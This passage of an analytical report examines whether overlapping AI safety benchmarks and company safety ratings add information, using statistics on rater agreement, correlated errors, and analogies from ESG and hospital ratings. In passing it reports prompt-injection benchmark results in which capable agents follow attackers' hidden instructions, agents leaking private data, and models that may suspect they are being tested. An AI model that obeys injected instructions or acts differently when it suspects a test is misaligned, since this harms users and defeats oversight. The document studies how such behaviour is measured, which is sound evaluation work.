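Unrelated rankings do not give a W of 0. If r is the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of rankings, then

W = (1 + (m − 1)r) / m.

With unrelated rankings r is 0 on average, so W averages 1/m, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks.

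Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10 for the eleven models with complete results. The p-value was 0.94, meaning that unrelated rankings would produce a W at least this high 94% of the time. The second formula gives an average correlation of −0.2 between two benchmarks, so there is no sign of agreement. The published scores, which are rounded, give a W of about 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties. Both are also below 0.25.

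Li and colleagues consider the result consistent with the benchmarks measuring independent aspects of safety. If so, the benchmarks are not duplicates, and dropping one would lose information. Even then, if their makers present all four as tests of "safety", a buyer who looks at only one could be badly misled about a model. The study shows that the choice of benchmark can change which model looks safest, but it includes no evidence on how buyers interpret the scores.

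The sample may also be too small to reveal modest agreement. With four benchmarks and eleven models, W would have to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Some of the rankings are also partly luck. Ten of the eleven models scored between 4% and 20% on AgentHarm, based on 50 tasks each, and most of their margins of error overlap. Luck can't explain all the differences, though, because Grok's margin of error on AgentHarm runs from 60% to 84%, while the next-worst model's goes no higher than 33%. Giving margins of error is better than common practice. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluations, cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

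Even testing many more models would not show whether these benchmarks measure different risks well or simply measure risk badly. To find out, researchers need to check whether tests of the same risk agree more closely than tests of different risks, which *EvalSafetyGap* calls convergent and discriminant evidence. Of these benchmarks, only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same risk. InjecAgent barely distinguished the models, because ten of the eleven scored 0%. But practically every AgentDojo attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while no InjecAgent attack did.

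Li and colleagues explain the 100% scores by saying that very capable agents follow every instruction they find, including an attacker's. They also found that models ranked in much the same order in four of AgentDojo's settings, such as banking and travel, and take this as confirmation that the weakness is real. This check would not catch a scoring mistake, such as counting blocked attacks as successful, if the same mistake affected every setting. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the overall result depends heavily on this benchmark. If AgentDojo's ranking were reversed, the published scores would show statistically significant agreement, with a W of about 0.56 after correcting for ties. Another team could usefully repeat the AgentDojo runs before anyone relies on the finding that these benchmarks disagree.

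### One set of scenarios, two institutes

When two organisations run the same test on the same models, a difference in results cannot come from a difference in the risk. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea did this in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). They wrote twelve office and personal tasks in which an agent might reveal private information with no attacker involved. In one, an assistant has to send a supplier a summary of their last meeting, using notes that also mention possibly suing the supplier.

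Each institute ran every scenario ten times on each of three unnamed models. The institutes shared the scoring criteria and the AI model that acted as judge, but each built its own testing software. Their set-ups differed in how long an agent could work, which tools were imitations, and how the agent talked to a simulated user.

Baek and colleagues stress that the scores varied between the institutes and conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software. But on the strictest measure, the results were mostly very close. This table gives the number of runs, out of 60, in which the agent completed the whole task correctly and handled all the data safely.

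| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's software | Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 10 | 9 |
| | B | 35 | 21 |
| | C | 14 | 16 |
| Korea's six | A | 12 | 12 |
| | B | 20 | 19 |
| | C | 10 | 11 |

The only large gap is for Model B on Singapore's scenarios. The model made more mistakes with the tasks when it ran on Korea's software, but it handled the data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's, so the institutes still agreed about safety.

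Some of the variation in the published percentages comes from how the institutes counted runs. Singapore left out 17 runs of Korea's scenarios that hit its step limit, but Korea had no such runs. Leaving safety aside, Model C got everything correct in 34 of the 52 runs that Singapore counted (65%), compared with 50% in Korea. If Singapore had counted Model C's eight unfinished runs as failures, its figure would have been 57%.

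Results on individual scenarios can also differ when the totals are similar. In one scenario about new employees, Model C was fully correct and safe in eight of ten runs on Korea's software, but in no more than four of ten on Singapore's. The order of the models also changed on one measure, the number of individual correctness criteria met on Korea's scenarios. Model A came last in Singapore's runs and first in Korea's. Baek and colleagues did not isolate the causes, so the differences could come from the tools, the simulated user or something else.

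Any mistakes by the shared judge could have affected both sets of results. People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 96% in Korea's. The disagreements were mostly about interpretation. In one case, an agent never opened the files that contained sensitive data. The judge passed it for keeping the data safe, while the human reviewer thought the agent had not been tested on this.

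### The international joint exercises

NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, has compared testing methods on a larger scale. Its members agree that outsiders should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They have held joint testing exercises to learn what makes results differ. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third exercise, which was the first to focus on agents.

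One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and duplicated little work. The institutes translated 156 tasks from English into eight other languages. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, and the other members then assessed the agents' behaviour in languages they knew. Australia, Japan and Korea also checked Singapore's assessments of the English results.

Human assessors often disagreed about what counted as safe, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some forced unclear cases into a pass or a fail, while others preferred to leave them unscored. The exercise also used two AI judges. One disagreed with the human assessors on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For example, they classed a user's request to transfer money from stolen accounts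 as harmless. In the later study by Singapore and Korea, people and the AI judge disagreed far less, probably in part because the study used narrow yes-or-no questions written for each scenario.

The exercise gives only limited support to Gaikwad's concern about English. Agents behaved slightly more safely in English overall, but this was true of only one of the two models.

In the other half, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models on hacking tasks from two benchmarks, InterCode and Cybench. They first checked that their set-ups were consistent, then each varied different settings. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did. In one set of runs, the stronger model solved about 68% of InterCode's tasks but only about 11% of Cybench's. Making the models' output more random worsened the stronger model's performance and had no clear effect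 on the other's. The institutes were somewhat surprised that changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect overall.

Faults in the tests also affected the scores. The institutes found these faults by reading records of what the agents had done. The instructions for one InterCode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. On another task, both models failed all ten attempts. In the attempt that the institutes examined, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of technical trouble in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's, although a more capable model might have found a way round some of the problems. Laboratories that run the same faulty task can get matching scores and all be wrong about the model.

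## When a second assessment adds information

People who defend overlapping assessments often argue that every assessor makes mistakes, and that different assessors' mistakes partly cancel when someone combines their results. If both are true, several assessors are more reliable than one.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, even with detailed criteria, reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a framework addresses a point "partially" (scored 25%) or "moderately" (50%).

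The second premise is less certain because it requires the assessors to be estimating the same thing, which may not be true of the four agent benchmarks on which Li and colleagues found no agreement. If one test measures resistance to hidden instructions and another measures willingness to break rules, averaging their scores does not improve the estimate of either. The premise also requires the assessors' errors to be at least partly unrelated.

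### How far errors cancel

Suppose that k raters score the same company and that someone averages their scores. Each rater's errors are zero on average and have variance s², meaning that the average squared error is s². Let r be the correlation between any two raters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the average then has variance

s²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

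The formula follows from the variance of the sum of the k errors, which is s² for each rater plus rs² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of raters. Averaging divides the sum by k, which divides its variance by k².

This table gives the result in multiples of s²:

| Number of raters | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
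| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, adding the second rater makes the typical error about 23% smaller. If the correlation is 0.8, the improvement is only about 5%. Two raters with a correlation of 0.2 are more accurate than any number of equally good raters with a correlation of 0.8, because at 0.8 shared mistakes account for 80% of the error variance, and adding more raters reduces only the other 20%.

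*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows more generally that sources with related errors provide only as much information as fewer independent ones, and it describes the upper limits on precision as "remarkably low". In the example above, five raters provide as much information as about 2.8 independent ones if r is 0.2, and about 1.2 if r is 0.8.

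The formula also assumes all the raters are equally good. Suppose the second rater's typical error is twice the first's. Even if their errors are unrelated, a plain average has a variance of 1.25s², where s² is now the first rater's variance, so a reader would do better to ignore the second rater. Giving the first rater four times as much weight would reduce the variance to 0.8s². But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the second rater is zero. A hasty second assessment that repeats some of the first one's mistakes can therefore add nothing, even for a reader who knows how much weight to give each.

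### What links the errors of AI raters

Nobody appears to have measured r for ratings of AI companies. The correlation of 0.89 between the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch is not an estimate of it, because that figure compares the raters' scores, and raters can agree either because both are right or because both make the same mistakes. If V is the variance in how safe the companies really are, and the errors are unrelated to this, the correlation between two raters' scores is

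(V + rs²) / (V + s²).

Suppose V is 4, s² is 1 and r is 0. The scores then have a correlation of 0.8, and averaging them halves the error variance. Now suppose V is 1, s² is 4 and r is 0.75. The correlation is again 0.8, but averaging reduces the error variance by only an eighth. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell these cases apart. To estimate r, researchers would have to compare the ratings with a more accurate measure of safety for at least some companies, perhaps from inspectors with access to internal records. Outsiders can't even calculate how far the AI Safety Index's seven panellists agree, because the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

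There is still good reason to think that r is well above zero, because most raters work from documents that the companies chose to publish. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Any rater who believed that promise would have rated xAI too highly. Raters who use these documents also lack the same information, such as how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

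Borrowed criteria also link assessments. SaferAI derived its 65 criteria from a 2025 proposal for managing AI risk that Siméon Campos wrote with colleagues, and Campos also co-wrote the study that applied them. Since the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators, an omission in the original proposal could affect both organisations' ratings.

Members of the same panel can also share errors. The institute's seven panellists all received the same evidence sheets, so if its staff missed an important document, the whole panel probably missed it. SaferAI's researchers revised their scores until few disagreements remained. Such discussion catches slips, which lowers s², but it can also spread one persuasive colleague's mistake, which raises r. Either way, the researchers' agreement does not count as several independent confirmations.

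The raters and their advisers also belong to a fairly small intellectual community. Many of SaferAI's criteria include practices that had broad support in a 2023 survey of experts led by Jonas Schuett, who also co-wrote the 2024 grading rubric for frameworks. Two of the institute's panellists belong to Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and one of them, David Krueger, was a founding research director at UK AISI. Other panellists have quite different backgrounds, such as Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Experts may share a view because it is correct, so these ties don't show that any rating is wrong. But if most of the field wrongly believed that a detailed framework makes a company safer, most raters would make the same mistake.

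Two evaluators with no ties to an AI company can still have highly correlated errors if they use the same flawed test. Independence from the company matters for a separate reason, which is that an evaluator with ties to it may be reluctant to criticise it. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their financial and governance ties to outside evaluators, and about those evaluators' commercial dependence on them.

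Correlated errors help when tracking change. If a panel is always too generous to a company by the same amount, the error cancels when a reader subtracts last year's score from this year's. If the errors in the two scores each have variance s² and their correlation is r, the error in the difference has variance 2s²(1 − r), which is 1.6s² when r is 0.2 but only 0.4s² when r is 0.8. Six of the institute's seven panellists had also graded the previous edition. Keeping the same panellists makes it easier to see whether a company has improved, but provides little check on whether its score was right.

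### Four studies of salt

Charity research has the same problem. Several organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, investigate which causes donors should support. In an online discussion about avoiding duplicated effort, one commenter estimated that at least four of them had studied salt and hypertension (high blood pressure) and reached fairly similar conclusions. The commenter saw this as evidence of poor coordination, but also passed on the defence that if a cause looks good to several organisations with different methods, it probably is good.

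Agreement between two assessments adds more information when the organisations worked more independently. In a report for the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), its managing director, Joel Tan, recommended salt reduction policies to prevent hypertension. Fairless (2024), in *Advocacy for salt intake reduction*, explored a similar idea for Ambitious Impact, which helps people start charities. Fairless thanked Tan for extensive support and advice, and said the research had benefited greatly from CEARCH's earlier work.

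It isn't clear whether both reports were among the commenter's four, but the second was certainly not an independent assessment. Using CEARCH's work probably made Fairless's report faster to write and more accurate, but also made its agreement with CEARCH less informative. Even organisations that had never spoken would have relied on much of the same published research. The evidence that reformulating foods lowers people's salt intake is mostly observational, so any weakness in those studies could mislead all four.

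The commenter also favoured duplication because one shallow and possibly mistaken report shouldn't rule out an idea for good. If a shallow study wrongly rejects a good idea 30% of the time, two studies with unrelated errors would both reject it only 9% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, both would reject it about 26% of the time, so the second study would hardly help.

The same arithmetic applies when two groups test an AI model for a dangerous capability and either could raise the alarm. But acting on any single alarm also increases the rate of false alarms. If each test gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless models, two independent tests will give at least one for 19% of them.

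### Why ratings of companies' conduct disagree

Critics of overlapping ratings object that readers often see conflicting scores and don't know how to interpret them. The best evidence comes from older rating industries.

Investors use ESG ratings to judge companies' environmental, social and governance conduct. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Some companies in one agency's top tenth were below average in others' ratings. Credit ratings from different agencies, which compete for business from the companies they rate, have a correlation of about 0.99. Berg and colleagues attribute the difference partly to creditworthiness having a fairly clear definition, the probability of default, which good ESG conduct lacks.

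To find out why, the researchers first sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and lobbying. They averaged each agency's indicators within each category, then estimated the weights that would best reproduce its overall ratings. This let them divide the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: agencies assess the same category differently | One judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
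| Scope: agencies cover different categories | Only one of them considers lobbying | 38% |
| Weight: agencies give the same categories different importance | One gives labour practices more weight than lobbying | 6% |

The exact shares depend on the method. In an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement, though weight was still minor.

The large share of disagreement that comes from measurement is bad news for readers. Agencies can reasonably differ about what matters, since investors do too, but they also disagreed about facts that anyone could look up. The correlation between agencies was only 0.59 on whether the same person was both chair and chief executive.

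Two of the ratings, KLD and MSCI, came from the same provider and probably used very similar data. Differences in measurement accounted for 17% of the disagreement between them, compared with 30–52% between MSCI and each of the other four agencies. This is consistent with the idea that raters who share data agree more about the facts, though the facts they agree on may still be wrong.

The study offers some support for the idea that errors cancel. The agencies agreed more about companies' overall environmental records (average correlation 0.53) than about water (0.36) or energy (0.38). This may be because each agency makes somewhat random mistakes in each category, which partly cancel when it combines the categories.

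Some of the mistakes were systematic, however. An agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others too. This "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. Analysts may form a general impression of a company and let it influence all their scores for that company. Berg and colleagues therefore warn that averaging several agencies' indicators may not solve the problem.

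Their warning applies most clearly to averages within a single agency, where one general impression can push many scores in the same direction. Errors in different agencies' impressions could still cancel out if the agencies formed those impressions separately, but not if a company's reputation had influenced all the agencies, or if they all marked companies down for leaving a questionnaire blank, as some ESG raters do.

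### Four lists of good hospitals

American patients can also choose between competing hospital ratings. *National hospital ratings systems share few common scores* (Austin, Jha and colleagues, 2015) compared four national systems, from U.S. News & World Report, Healthgrades, the Leapfrog Group and Consumer Reports, using data from July 2012 to July 2013. It identified the hospitals that each system rated as especially good or bad.

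Of the 844 hospitals that at least one of four rating systems named as high performers, 85 were named by two systems, three by three and none by all four, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Three of the systems also listed poorly performing hospitals. No hospital was on all three lists, and 15 were on two. Healthcare Dive noted that some hospitals rated highly by one system were among the lowest in others.

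Some of this disagreement was inevitable. Healthgrades' list of America's best hospitals has only 100 places, so at least 744 of the 844 could not have been on it. The systems also had different eligibility rules. The few hospitals that did well in one system and badly in another are therefore better evidence of conflict than the small overlap between the lists of good hospitals.

The systems also had different aims. In an interview with The Hospitalist, Austin said that U.S. News wanted to identify the best centres for the most complicated cases, while Leapfrog focused on protecting patients from errors and infections. A hospital can be excellent at rare operations but careless about infections, so a patient who knew what each list measured could learn from both.

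Patients may not know how the ratings differ. Austin and colleagues thought the differences were "likely unclear to most stakeholders", in a passage quoted by the American Hospital Association (2015). This is plausible, but they did not test what patients understood. Their study and the one by Berg and colleagues both show that competing ratings can differ widely, but neither measured how much confusion results. Berg and colleagues studied agencies' scores, not investors' reactions to them.

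### When disagreement is useful

Defenders of multiple ratings reply that disagreement is informative as long as the raters publish their methods, because readers can then find out why two scores differ and decide which is more relevant to them. Austin and colleagues recommended full transparency for this reason, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *National Hospital Rating Systems Disagree on Best and Worst Hospitals* (2015). Investors can also buy rating agencies' individual indicators and choose their own categories and weights.

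Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) also argue that, although agencies disagree, ESG ratings contain useful information, especially about how ESG conduct relates to stock returns. They oppose making all agencies use one standard because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate, and would discourage the search for a better one. The same concern applies to AI safety, where raters have had much less time to learn what predicts good conduct.

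The case for a second assessment is strongest when the ratings differ in scope or weighting. For example, AI Lab Watch publishes its weights, so readers can trace why Meta scores higher than xAI.

The reply fails if the rater doesn't disclose an important part of its method. Austin complained that Healthgrades did not publish how it adjusted its results for patients' risk, which matters because a hospital that treats sicker patients will usually have more deaths. The reply also fails if readers never look at the method. NEJM Journal Watch's commentary doubted that ordinary patients would appreciate the subtleties in the small print. Officials with expert staff might study two AI safety ratings closely, but someone who sees the grades in a news story probably won't.

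When raters disagree about the facts, even readers who study their methods may not be able to tell which is right. Published methods can show how two agencies reached opposite conclusions about a company's labour practices, but readers need the underlying evidence to judge between them. SaferAI publishes quotations and reasons that let readers check a disputed score against the framework itself, though this means repeating some of the assessment.

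Disagreements between raters can be hard to interpret. Stelling and colleagues rated Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, while other raters put Google DeepMind ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to a difference in scope. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel graded the companies' frameworks alone, after reading evidence that drew on SaferAI's, and gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Scope can't easily explain why the panel's order differs from SaferAI's. There may be no real disagreement, because a one-point gap is small and the companies had updated their frameworks since SaferAI's study. Readers can't tell without the panellists' individual grades and reasons.

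## What overlapping work costs and what it insures against

A second assessment can add information and still cost more than it is worth. But critics can't show waste just by pointing to two groups that do similar work. They need four premises, all true of the same project:

1. The project uses scarce inputs, such as skilled staff.
2. The second group learns little by using them.
3. Something more valuable goes undone.
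4. The inputs could have gone to that more valuable work instead.

Any number of raters can read the same company safety framework, although each spends hours on it. The inputs that can run short are computing, skilled staff, early access to models, expert reviewers, and the time that company staff spend on outsiders' questions.

### How scarce the inputs are

Computing is the easiest input to price. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared AI agents on nine benchmarks. The average evaluation cost $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive. The researchers left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the most expensive one because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the project's total at about $40,000 for 21,730 task attempts, or just under $2 each.

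Recent models can cost much more to evaluate. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work on the Earth's systems and natural hazards, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5, but less than $45 on each of the two cheapest models. Running it on the ten models with comparable list prices cost about $13,600 in total. These benchmarks mostly measure usefulness, but a safety test that lets an agent work for as long will probably cost about as much.

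Careful evaluators also have to repeat their runs. Ten attempts were too few to show how often Kimi K3 could complete its simulated attack. Ten runs of EarthVerse on Claude Fable 5 would cost about $33,000. Adjusting the set-up takes more runs. *EarlyEval* (2026) notes that developers may need dozens while improving an agent, and that one run of a single software benchmark can cost over $2,200.

A second group can save money by choosing carefully what to repeat. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cost per task on SWE-bench Verified, a popular software benchmark, ranged from 8 cents to $32 depending on the model and the software around it. A group that suspects a fault in someone else's testing software could first look for it with a cheap model.

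Whether these sums are a serious obstacle depends on who pays. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that the newest benchmarks are becoming too expensive for academic and independent researchers, and that this has helped private testing firms such as Artificial Analysis grow. But $13,600 is little for a government institute with a large technical staff, and METR gets free use of companies' models.

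Skilled staff are harder to come by. To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs to know how long its tasks take skilled people. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took them eight hours or less, so METR has to build longer ones as models improve. If it added 50 tasks of 40 hours each and had three people attempt every task, the timing alone would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's full-time work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring the time horizon at a 99% success rate instead of the usual 50% would require many more tasks, and faulty tasks would distort the result more.

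A second group that built its own tasks from scratch would have to do all this again, but its tasks would have different faults. That has some value, since a wrong file name in one InterCode task spoiled four of ten attempts.

Early access is scarce because companies decide who may test a model before its release, and for how long. A US government framework for testing advanced models may make them more reluctant to grant it. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* relays reports that the framework encourages companies to share a model only when it is nearly ready for release, and that company employees can't use the model once the government has it. If so, a second tester who starts after the first has finished makes the company wait longer to use its own model. Testing at the same time would avoid most of that delay.

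Few companies seem to have too many outside checks, however. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index concluded that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Most companies need a first independent review more urgently than a second.

Company staff also have limited time or willingness to help outsiders. When Stein-Perlman put questions to AI companies, one Anthropic employee replied with corrections and two pieces of information that had not been public. *Questions for labs* records that no other company had yet sent substantive corrections. Only five of nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's latest survey. The others may have been too busy or may have preferred not to answer. Either way, a rater who repeats another's questions risks using up goodwill. The institute reduces the need for repeat questions by publishing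 the full responses, which other raters can use.

Expert reviewers have other demanding jobs. One of the institute's seven panellists chairs the programme of a major machine learning conference, another directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and a third sits on a United Nations advisory body. An organisation setting up a second panel of similar standing would probably approach many of the same people. There is little sign of competition for them so far, because SaferAI and AI Lab Watch did their own scoring.

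### Whether the inputs had a better use

The second premise, that the second group learns little, is true of only some projects. A team that copies out the commitments in twelve safety frameworks after SaferAI has done so will learn very little, but a team that reruns AgentDojo might overturn the finding that four agent benchmarks disagree.

There is good evidence for the third premise, because important work is clearly going undone. The institute's reviewers found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. One reviewer called this "a big threat vector". None of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed tested whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it summarises its own memory.

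It's harder to show that overlap caused these gaps. An uplift trial needs volunteers, specialists who can judge their work, and a lot of time. Someone who reads company policies for a living can't easily run one, so cancelling a second policy rating would not produce a trial. But a team that has already built a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory has most of the skills needed for the memory test, so the argument that overlap is wasteful is much stronger against a seventh benchmark of that kind.

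Redirecting money can also be difficult. AI Lab Watch had no funding, so closing it would have freed no grant money for others. It did take Stein-Perlman's time, and people's time can have valuable uses outside research. In an online discussion among effective altruists, one contributor guessed that some people in prominent jobs in the movement could instead expect to earn several million dollars to donate, mostly because of a small chance of very large earnings. If that is right, a redundant project by such a person costs far more than their salary.

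The fourth premise also assumes that the first group could have hired the people who work for the second. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, has argued that new organisations do the field little harm. Some people will work only in an office, or can't move to another country, so a second organisation may employ people who would otherwise not have done safety work.

### Several attempts at an unsolved problem

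One economic case for parallel effort comes from research on weapons by Richard Nelson, an economist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), Nelson found the case clearest when engineers want a large advance, don't know which approach is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the finished system. In a 1961 article on the same subject, he warned that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

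*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through the main example from that article. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. A good design takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while any other takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish a good one, if there is one.

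| Prototypes | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |

The second prototype saves time and money because it makes the expensive kind of development less likely. If a month's delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. But if the first two designs shared the same flaw, so that they were always both good or both bad, the second prototype would add $10 million without any benefit. Building both would cost $100 million on average and still take 58 months.

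Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force tests one design at a time and stops at the first good one, with at most three tries, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Building two prototypes at once is then better only if a month's delay costs more than about half a million dollars. Trying designs in sequence becomes more attractive when each team can learn from the last failure. For AI safety, the argument for parallel attempts therefore depends partly on urgency, and it is stronger if a new generation of models will arrive before the second team has had its turn.

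The same reasoning applies to any problem that needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the formula subtracts this from 1 to get the chance that at least one succeeds. With p = 0.3, the second attempt adds 0.21 to that chance and the third adds about 0.15. The table compares this with two cases in which the attempts are not independent.

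| Attempts | Independent | All rely on an assumption that is 40% likely to be true | All share the same flaw, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

In the middle case, each attempt has a 75% chance of success if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false. However many groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed 40%. For example, suppose several groups want to detect when a model suspects it is being tested, and all of them search its written reasoning for signs of suspicion. If models can suspect a test without writing about it, every group's method will miss those cases.

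Researchers are quite likely to share an assumption without planning to. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* observes that many possible approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge, so different groups may well choose the same one. Some duplication happens even by chance. When Scherer simulated 100 projects that each picked one of 100 opportunities at random, about 36 picked one that another had already taken.

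Parallel attempts are easier to justify for unsolved measurement problems than for routine grading, partly because each attempt is less likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the second adds almost as much as the first. If a competent reader has a 95% chance of correctly recording whether a safety framework names a risk officer, a second reader raises the chance that at least one of them is right by less than five percentage points.

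The formula also assumes that people can recognise a success. Researchers could check a method for detecting when a model suspects it is being tested by training a model to behave differently in tests and seeing whether the method detects this. If one of four methods works, everyone can adopt it and drop the others. When four raters give a company different grades, however, readers can't tell which grade is right. They can average the grades, but the gain then depends on how much the raters' errors cancel out.

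Even for unsolved problems, groups left to themselves may make too many attempts. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a probability model to show how this can happen among competing firms. Suppose a solution is worth $1 million, and each attempt costs $180,000 and independently has a 30% chance of success. A second attempt adds $210,000 in expected value, so it is worthwhile. A third adds only $147,000, which is less than it costs. But if all successful groups share the credit equally, a third group that values full credit at $1 million can expect about $219,000 worth of credit, so it will go ahead. About $72,000 of that comes from the other two groups' expected shares.

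Seeing someone else publish first can discourage a researcher. One newcomer to AI governance research dropped a project after another paper appeared, feeling there was nothing distinct left to contribute. In the same online discussion, a researcher who hires people in the field sympathised but said that independent attempts at one question often improve the overall quality of the work, because teams have different ideas and emphases. The researcher would not hold it against applicants if similar work had come out at the same time as theirs. The field gets the benefit of a second view only if both teams finish, and in this case the newcomer stopped after preparatory work.

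### When the only provider stops

Overlap can also be insurance. If only one organisation does a job and it closes, nobody does the job until someone else learns how.

AI Lab Watch is one example of this. Stein-Perlman's launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". Lightcone, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, later helped by designing the rebuilt site. In September 2025 Stein-Perlman announced that maintenance had ended and said someone else might take over. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 report still gave 15 September 2025 as the date of the last update.

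The institute has continued one part of the project, the list of companies' published safety research, but other parts had no obvious successor. One was Stein-Perlman's companion site, which examined companies' own tests for dangerous capabilities. AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* called it "approximately the only analysis" of those tests, as far as Stein-Perlman knew, and announced plans to cover safeguards too. The site was last updated on 1 September 2025. Another was a page of companies' promises, which Stein-Perlman had intended to keep current, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments*.

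The damage was smallest where other groups already did similar work. Readers who want to know which companies lead on safety can still consult the AI Safety Index, and the Seoul Tracker and SaferAI cover some of the promises. The index also assesses how companies test for dangerous capabilities, but it gives only one letter grade for all of risk assessment. Readers who want a close reading of one company's tests have lost more. The old pages are still useful as a record, but they predate changes such as Anthropic's new safety framework of February 2026.

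Keeping a second rater as insurance can be expensive. Suppose a rater has a 20% chance of closing in any year, and a year without any rating would do $500,000 of harm. A second rater with the same but independent risk of closing lowers the chance of having no rating from 20% to 4%. That protection is worth 16% of $500,000, or $80,000 a year. If the second rater costs $300,000 a year, the work it does while both are running has to be worth at least $220,000 to justify the cost. If both depend on one donor who might withdraw, the second provides much less protection.

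Publishing a rater's data and methods, or training someone to take over, requires fewer resources than maintaining a duplicate. The institute could extend Stein-Perlman's list of research because the list was public, and nobody had to maintain a duplicate in the meantime.

Effective altruists have discussed sole providers in other fields too. One forum post argued that when a single organisation serves a niche, people hesitate to criticise it because the work might end if it lost its funding. With two organisations, donors can support the better one without abandoning the cause. A commenter added that a second organisation can serve as a backup and help people whom the first turns away. The post made an exception for communication platforms, which work best when everyone uses the same one, but suggested that organisations in that position should meet a higher standard and make it easy for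 others to build on their work. The same exception may apply to some shared testing infrastructure.

Staff at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors and charities, have said they would welcome several more organisations like their own. One staff member argued that demand for such research far exceeded what Rethink Priorities could supply, and that another organisation could check its work for blind spots. At the time, the staff member trusted only Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to do this well, and its people were very busy. The staff member also estimated, while admitting possible bias, that Rethink Priorities' work was extremely cost-effective. If so, new competitors would be worth funding until the next one achieved much less per dollar.

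A colleague agreed that there should be more such organisations, but pointed out that each has fixed start-up costs and that an existing organisation's record is a fairly good guide to its future work. Much of the argument is also about capacity. If donors have a hundred unanswered questions, two research organisations can take fifty each without overlapping. AI safety raters can't divide the work as easily, because most readers want to know about the same few companies.

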